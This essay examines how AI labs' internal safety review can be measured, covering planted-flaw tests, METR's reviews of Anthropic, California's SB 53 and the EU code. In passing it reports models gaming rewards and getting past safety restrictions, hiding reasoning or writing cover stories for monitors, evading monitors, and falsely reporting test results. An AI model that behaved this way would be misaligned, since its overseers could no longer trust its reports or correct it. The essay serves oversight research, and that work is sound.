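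The sources said that a more capable model finds more ways to cheat for reward during reinforcement learning, including getting around safety restrictions. They also said that companies have relied on reading a model's written reasoning, but some of the newest models hide their reasoning or write a cover story for whoever is monitoring them. OpenAI's published findings on Astra support a weaker version of the claim about hidden reasoning, since Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to.

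Employees disagree about what to do. Some think the problems are fixable, while others want their companies to stop training new models. A third group would keep future frontier models inside the labs and let outsiders benefit through products built with them. Several employees said they feared that executives would choose profit over safety or had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. These include reviews that a model must now pass before staff can use it. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", that its responsibility began in training, and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. Anthropic's first point is a good reply to people who want labs to keep their strongest models internal. The model that attacked Hugging Face was internal, and a lab that never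 releases its best model can still use it to build the next one.

More than two dozen people is a lot for a story like this, but they are a tiny share of the thousands who work at the two companies. Worried employees are also more likely than contented ones to talk to a journalist. The one delay the story mentions, to the pretraining of an Anthropic model, is apparently the one already in the table. The employees' doubts would become another case if one of the companies cancelled a scheduled release or went ahead with it over its reviewers' objections.

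### Which cases become public

Labs have good reasons to publicise restraint. OpenAI and Anthropic spent much of 2026 preparing to go public while trying to convince governments to trust them. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House that it was slowing Astra down, and Amodei wrote that Anthropic had given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead "at many points". He could well be right, but a company chooses which of these occasions to describe.

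People who leave AI labs tend to publicise their defeats, since someone who won most of their arguments has less reason to resign and less of a story to tell. In February, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) described experts at several labs quitting in protest or going public with their worries. In September, Fortune (2026) covered an Anthropic researcher's resignation and quoted a warning that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Leavers know things that outsiders don't, but they often have several motives. One of those who left Anthropic in February did so partly to write poetry. Others can't speak freely because they signed confidentiality agreements or, like the three people OpenAI dismissed in October, are in a dispute with their former employer.

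Corrections made early leave the least public evidence. Suppose a safety researcher sees during training that a model has started to report false test results, and a colleague changes the reward the same afternoon. The model comes out on time and behaves well. The company may never mention the episode, and the researcher has no reason to resign over it. The public may also never learn of cases where a reviewer objects, is overruled and goes back to work.

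The size of this gap matters more than any single case. Suppose a lab's reviewers raise 40 serious concerns in a year. The lab announces three of the changes it makes in response, and former staff reveal two concerns that it ignored. Judging by these five public cases, the lab seems to act on 60% of concerns. If it quietly acted on 30 of the other 35, the true figure is 33 out of 40, or about 83%. If it quietly acted on only five, the true figure is eight out of 40, or 20%.

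The record is also uneven across companies. OpenAI accounts for six of the fourteen cases in the table and Anthropic for four, partly because both publish a lot and have many former employees who speak publicly. xAI accounts for one. Its reviewers may rarely have objected, or they may have objected often and been overruled without anyone reporting it.

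## How to tell working review from rubber-stamping

The public cases are too few and too selective to show how often a lab follows its reviewers' advice. Someone with access to internal records could estimate this much better, but the share of plans a reviewer approves, though the easiest number to collect, is not much help.

Suppose two organisations each send a reviewer 100 plans, and each reviewer approves 98. At the first, staff submit whatever they draft. At the second, they drafted 110 plans, dropped ten and reworked 20 because they expected the reviewer to refuse them, and submitted the other 100. The approval rate is the same, so it's better to measure what the reviewer changed:

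reviewer's effect = refusals + changes + withdrawals − those that would have happened anyway

Changes include conditions the reviewer attaches and reworking that staff do in advance. Suppose bad weather would have stopped one of the two refused plans at each organisation anyway, and an alert manager at the second organisation would have caught 12 of the 30 plans that staff dropped or reworked.

| | First organisation | Second organisation |
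|---|---|---|
| Approved | 98 of 100 | 98 of 100 |
| Refused | 2 | 2 |
| Reworked before submission | 0 | 20 |
| Withdrawn before submission | 0 | 10 |
| Would have happened anyway | 1 | 13 |
| Reviewer's effect | 1 | 19 |

The count gives a small correction the same weight as a cancelled massacre, so a researcher should also estimate how much harm each change avoided. Changes that only made an action possible should be counted separately. The researcher should also check what happened to the ten withdrawn plans. If staff carried them out under an exception such as self-defence, they were avoiding the reviewer, and the true effect is smaller than 19.

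The tests below help to estimate what would have happened anyway, or at least show whether the reviewer can recognise a bad plan.

### Logs and overrides

The simplest improvement is a dated log of each draft, the reviewer's advice, the final decision and who made it. The log would not include plans that staff abandoned before submitting them. To find those, a researcher could ask a random sample of planners each month what they had dropped and why.

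People who know that outsiders may read the log will write for those outsiders. A company's lawyers may prefer that staff raise doubts by phone, because a court can demand written records. So a log that shows no disagreement could mean that the disagreement happened elsewhere.

Leaders who override a reviewer's advice should have to record the decision and their reasons. If a lab has had 50 launches, six objections and two overrides, its reviewer at least tells executives things they don't want to hear. If there were no objections, the developers may be excellent, or the reviewer may be finding out what the chief executive wants before giving an opinion. Checking what happened after each override would help show who tended to be right.

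### Planted flaws

A more direct test is to slip deliberately flawed plans in among the real ones. Airports already test their screeners this way. In one set of American tests, whose results leaked in 2015, undercover investigators got fake weapons or explosives past the screeners 67 times out of 70. Screeners at American airports were finding more than 2,000 guns a year at the time, so the large number they stopped didn't mean they were catching most of the weapons that came through.

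In a targeting cell, the planted flaw might be a three-month-old picture of the target. In a lab, it might be a safety report based on tests of an earlier model. Somebody outside the team would have to make sure nobody acted on a planted plan if the reviewer approved it.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data all found the goal. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. A reviewer may therefore miss a flaw because of poor access rather than carelessness, so a test of reviewers should record how much access they had.

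If a reviewer catches four of 20 planted flaws, the best estimate is that they catch 20% of flaws. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 6% to 44%, but it excludes both 50% and 2%. A reviewer who caught half of all flaws would catch four or fewer in only about one in 170 such tests, and someone who refused 2% of plans at random would catch four or more in fewer than one in 1,000.

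The result also affects how to interpret a 98% approval rate. If the reviewer was right to refuse the two real plans they refused, and they catch a fifth of serious flaws, then about ten of the 100 plans were probably flawed and they approved eight of those. At the ends of the interval, they could have approved as few as three flawed plans or more than 30. Testing the reviewer on 200 planted flaws would narrow the interval a lot. If they caught 40, it would be about 15% to 26%.

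These figures apply to real plans only if the planted flaws are about as hard to spot as real ones. Reviewers who know about the tests may start refusing more plans in general, so the researcher should also count the sound plans they refuse.

### Comparing teams and checking approvals

Comparing teams with and without review is misleading if the organisation sends its reviewers to the hardest cases. Choosing cases for review at random solves this. For example, a lab that exempts small updates from full review could still fully review one in ten of them, chosen at random. If the reviewers keep finding serious problems in those updates, the exemption is too wide. This is fairly safe because it only adds review.

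An organisation can also have independent reviewers re-examine a random sample of approved plans without knowing they were approved. These reviewers should first see only what the original reviewer knew, because hindsight makes failures look obvious. After the Baghuz strike, by contrast, the unit that carried it out also assessed it.

If independent reviewers re-examine 50 approvals and find no mistakes, the true rate of mistakes could still be as high as about 6%. That rate may be tolerable for ordinary product faults, but not for faults that could cause a catastrophe.

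### METR's checks on Anthropic

METR's series of reviews of Anthropic is the nearest thing to a public re-examination of a lab's own safety judgment. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of its models' misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which includes a review by Claude, supports that rating with eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to be very good at doing harm covertly and that severe misalignment Anthropic hasn't noticed is very unlikely to pervade a model's behaviour. Anthropic thought it only "somewhat likely" that it could prevent catastrophic harm if such misalignment did exist.

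In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples left out of the public one, and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it, but redacted nothing, and METR didn't change its conclusions.

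Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause one, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. That reason weakens as models become more capable.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The withheld examples also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

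METR (2026) had raised a similar problem in March, when it disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how likely Anthropic's alignment tests were to detect a misaligned model. A good result is weak evidence of alignment if a misaligned model would have got one too.

In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of an Anthropic model automating research was very low but found Anthropic's evidence for this inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

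In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepted that catastrophic risk had been low. Anthropic had said its July models had not crossed its early warning threshold for automated research, but METR thought they might already have done so.

METR accepted Anthropic's view of the overall risk in May, October and November, an approval rate of 100%. But it also found a counting error, disputed a threshold and explained which parts of the argument it didn't trust, which a reviewer who was only rubber-stamping would not do. The effect of METR's reviews is less clear. Anthropic was expected to revise its February report after METR's comments, but METR's doubts about Anthropic's ability to detect misalignment were much the same in October as in March.

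In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), the blogger SE Gyges argues that METR can't be a real check on Anthropic. He points out that some METR staff have close friends at AI companies and that METR shares a research centre with some lab employees. An accountant with such ties might have to step aside. He also says that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has.

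METR's access has since improved. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access much like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that six people got desks, company equipment and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk assessors have. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what falls into those categories. The company has compared the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside banks, but Anthropic, unlike a bank, can remove its examiners.

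The first results show that better access can make a review harder for readers to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. In October, METR had seen fairly little and could publish its whole review. In November it had seen far more, but readers had to take much of the review on trust.

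A few weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. One reason was that outsiders could then judge the evaluators too. If evaluators publish only a verdict, a company can choose friendly ones and nobody will be able to tell.

Anthropic has also let outsiders see what its own reviewers thought. Bowman, Wagner et al. (2025) published their assessment of the company's models, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, alongside a review by two named colleagues who hadn't written the report. METR had access to drafts of both documents for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and both were revised before publication. Readers can therefore see the two colleagues' final views, but not every objection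 they raised along the way.

### What California requires

Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily, but California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, requires labs to give outsiders some information. Its strictest duties apply to companies with revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A model trained with less computing power is not covered, however capable it is.

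These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk, use outside evaluators and make sure that staff carry out their procedures. If they change the framework significantly, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment and say how far outsiders were involved.

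This lets outsiders compare a company's rules with its conduct, as the Midas Project did when it accused OpenAI of breaking the law. It shows almost nothing about disagreement inside the company, which can summarise a risk assessment without mentioning that the chief executive overruled the safety staff. Companies may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details but must keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could still see what was redacted.

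Anthropic, like OpenAI, has a separate framework for legal compliance. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays Nathan Calvin's complaint that this framework contains no binding rules on internal deployment. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

SB 53 also requires companies to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These incidents include loss of control that injures or kills someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

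The reports mostly concern failures. If a reviewer catches a dangerous fault before it does any harm, there may be no incident to report, so the state learns little about reviews that worked. The state may not hear about lapses either. In August, Anthropic disclosed that some of its agents had run unmonitored with access to sensitive resources, one of several lapses that Mowshowitz lists in *Anthropic Risk Report*. A lapse like that need not count as a critical safety incident if nobody is hurt, and the company itself makes the initial decision about what it has to report. The public will see only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027.

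Of SB 53's provisions, the whistleblower rules are the most likely to expose a disagreement. They protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. These employees can report to the state attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, give whoever made the report monthly updates, and pass reports to their directors every quarter.

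Most disagreements inside a lab are less dramatic than that. A researcher who wanted two more weeks of testing might not have reasonable cause to believe that the launch posed a specific and substantial danger. The list of people employees may safely report to doesn't include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR, although other laws may give some protection. A lack of complaints could mean that staff are satisfied or that they are afraid.

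### What the European code adds

The European Union asks for more detail, but most of it goes to a regulator. Its voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

Under that chapter, a company sends the EU's AI Office a report on each of its most capable models. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable, state what conditions would make that justification fail, and describe how the company decided to go ahead. OpenAI says its written justification draws on recommendations from its Safety Advisory Group, and on outside experts "as available and appropriate".

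A regulator who reads that justification can at least ask what the group recommended and whether leadership followed it, which is more useful than a published summary of test results. But the code doesn't require a company to include the dissent of a reviewer who was overruled, and if colleagues persuaded a reviewer to drop an objection just before the decision, the objection may not be recorded at all. The public sees at most a summary of the justification.

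The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, ranging from two days (for major disruption to critical infrastructure) to 15 days (for some other harms). Under the code, companies should tell staff about their whistleblowing policy every year, and someone in each company should give the board independent assurance that the risk process works, roughly as an internal auditor would.

### Internal audit

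Jonas Schuett, who studies how AI companies manage risk, has argued that every frontier developer needs an internal audit team. He draws on the "three lines" model from other industries. At a lab, developers would manage the risks of what they build, safety staff would advise and challenge them, and auditors would check whether this worked. The auditors would be independent of senior management and report directly to the board.

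An auditor could run most of the tests described above but wouldn't decide whether to release a model. The auditor might compare the safety group's advice on 20 past releases with what leadership did, interview people who had objected, and plant a few flawed risk reports. Schuett suggests that auditors could also be a contact point for whistleblowers.

In 2020, Deborah Raji and colleagues proposed that auditors follow a system through its development and collect documents at each stage. An auditor who collects notes every month might learn of early corrections that one who arrives a year later would miss.

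Schuett admits that internal audit slows work down, that management can capture the auditors, and that auditors are only useful if they can recognise bad practice. They are also company employees who report their findings to the board. Internal audit could therefore uncover more disagreement than either law without the public learning about it.

A regulator could fix part of this by requiring labs to publish a few totals, such as "Reviewers objected to seven of 60 decisions, and leaders overruled two." These totals would give away no trade secrets, but executives might encourage a few harmless objections to make the numbers look better. The share of planted flaws that reviewers catch would be harder to fake, provided that someone outside the company chose the flaws.
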